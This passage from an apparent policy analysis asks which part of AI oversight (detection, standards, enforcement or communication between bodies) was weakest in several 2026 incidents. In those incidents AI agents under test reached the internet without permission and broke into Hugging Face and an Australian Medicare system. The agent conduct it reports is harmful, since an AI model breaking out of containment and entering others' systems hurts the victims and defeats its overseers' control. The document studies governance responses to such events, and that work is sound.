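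For example, a rule could require a developer to stop a test as soon as an agent reaches the internet without permission, and to restart it only after finding the cause. If OpenAI had followed that rule in late May, it would have stopped the test about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the on-call staff on 27 June would not have had to decide whether the evidence was serious enough. This is an inference from the timeline, and it assumes that the team would have recognised the May event as a trigger. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers did not understand the event's wider significance until July, but a rule with a simple trigger helps most when people do not yet understand what they are seeing.

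### The case for behaviour-modification

People who want tougher enforcement could argue as follows:

1. Developers compete to release models, so they have reasons to continue despite warnings.
2. Only a believable threat of serious consequences will reliably outweigh those reasons.
3. The EU has not used its strongest powers, state fines are small, and the White House Accord is voluntary.
4. Therefore, stronger or more frequent enforcement would add most to control.

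The slow official response to the Hugging Face intrusion supports the third premise, but OpenAI's response is the best evidence against the second. OpenAI paused its work, delayed a model and rebuilt parts of its monitoring without a fine or a formal order from the Commission. Embarrassment, worried customers and the prospect of lawsuits may have been enough to make it act.

Even without a detailed AI statute, the US government has also influenced developers. In June, President Trump ordered federal reviews of the most powerful AI systems before their public release. According to DW, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 after delaying it at the government's request. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the administration also temporarily restricted OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their technology from American adversaries.

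But informal pressure has limits. OpenAI decided what to change and when to resume, and outsiders could not easily check whether two weeks was long enough. The cases of weakened monitoring that it described in October are poor evidence on that question, because they may reflect problems that remained or new monitoring that caught things the old system would have missed.

None of the three incidents directly tests behaviour-modification, because in none of them did a developer refuse an authority's order to stop, or pay a fine and carry on despite the order. Behaviour-modification may well be the weakest component, but the 2026 incidents provide less evidence for this than for the other answers.

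### The case for the joins

The last argument is that the components exist but do not connect:

1. In both break-ins, somebody had information that could have prevented or reduced the harm.
2. Somebody had the authority to act on it.
3. The information arrived late, or the people who received it did not see what it meant.
4. Therefore, better links between the people and bodies involved would add most to control.

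According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, companies build the systems, independent evaluators check them, and governments have at least some authority to stop them, but no structure connects the three. The same problem exists inside a single government. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI offered the EU access to a new model earlier in 2026, the Commission had not yet decided who would get it. The candidates included the AI Office, the department that contains it, and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

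The Medicare breach is the clearest example. OpenAI knew about it for at least 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. It then emailed a public inbox, and Australia's AI Safety Institute, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Prime Minister's office took nine days to hear about it. Each body might have acted sooner if the previous one had called it directly.

This explanation is perhaps too easy to apply, because after almost any failure an investigator can find someone who knew something and someone else who should have been told. In the series model, an inspector's report that nobody reads already lowers the chance of correction after detection, so the joins are not a fourth component.

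The explanation is still useful because it suggests different fixes. In the Medicare case, perfect communication within the Australian government would have saved at most 9 of the 92 days. A five-day reporting rule would have saved at least 24, and immediate detection by OpenAI up to 54. Detection was therefore the largest source of delay. But searching billions of agent runs as they happen is expensive, while sending an email a month earlier costs almost nothing. A government with little money should probably start with the reporting rule, even if detection is the weaker component.

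### The EU, the states and the federal government

The weakest component differs between jurisdictions because each government built a different part of the loop first. The last row of the table is an inference from the incidents and the rules, not a published finding.

| | EU | US states | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, with a disputed exemption for testing | Mainly the company's own framework | Voluntary promises, and reviews before release |
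| Response to the incidents | Talks, then requests for information | Demands to preserve documents, subpoenas and a Californian lawsuit | A voluntary accord that covers unintended access to computer systems |
| Weakest component | Information-gathering | Standard-setting | Behaviour-modification |

The EU has the strongest formal powers of the three, but doubling the maximum fine would have made little difference in 2026 because the Commission had not established a breach. With more technical staff and more direct access to developers' records, the Commission could have answered the November questions much sooner, and then either opened a case or dropped the matter.

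This conclusion depends on how the courts read the research exemption. Constantin reports that one of the first topics in the Commission's requests to advanced developers was whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of. If the exemption covers everything that happens during testing, the Commission may have no power to demand an answer about models still in development. In that case, the EU should change the standard first, because better inspectors would be investigating conduct the Act does not regulate.

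State attorneys general have been readier to act, but have had to rely mostly on older laws. SB 53's reporting rules can exclude a break-in that hurts nobody, so California might have found no violation even if it had known everything about the July intrusion the day it happened. A containment rule, or a duty to report any serious break-in, would therefore help more than better detection of incidents the law already covers. Once such a rule existed, the low maximum penalty would probably become the next problem.

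The weakest component is least certain at the federal level, because officials and companies settle much of their business in private. The accord's promise to protect against unintended access is fairly specific, but breaking it is not an offence. The government has shown that it can delay a release, but not that it can halt an internal test, such as the one where the Hugging Face attack began.

None of the three governments is responsible for telling the others' neighbours and allies. Virkkunen has warned that incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion often cross borders and are likely to happen again. Yet neither the EU Code nor the state laws require a developer to notify a foreign government when the developer's agent breaks into that government's systems. The open letter to EU leaders asks them to support Canada's proposed international Technology Stability Board for AI. Australia would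 have benefited from a simpler rule requiring a developer to tell the victim's government within days of discovering such a break-in, at an address that somebody checks around the clock.
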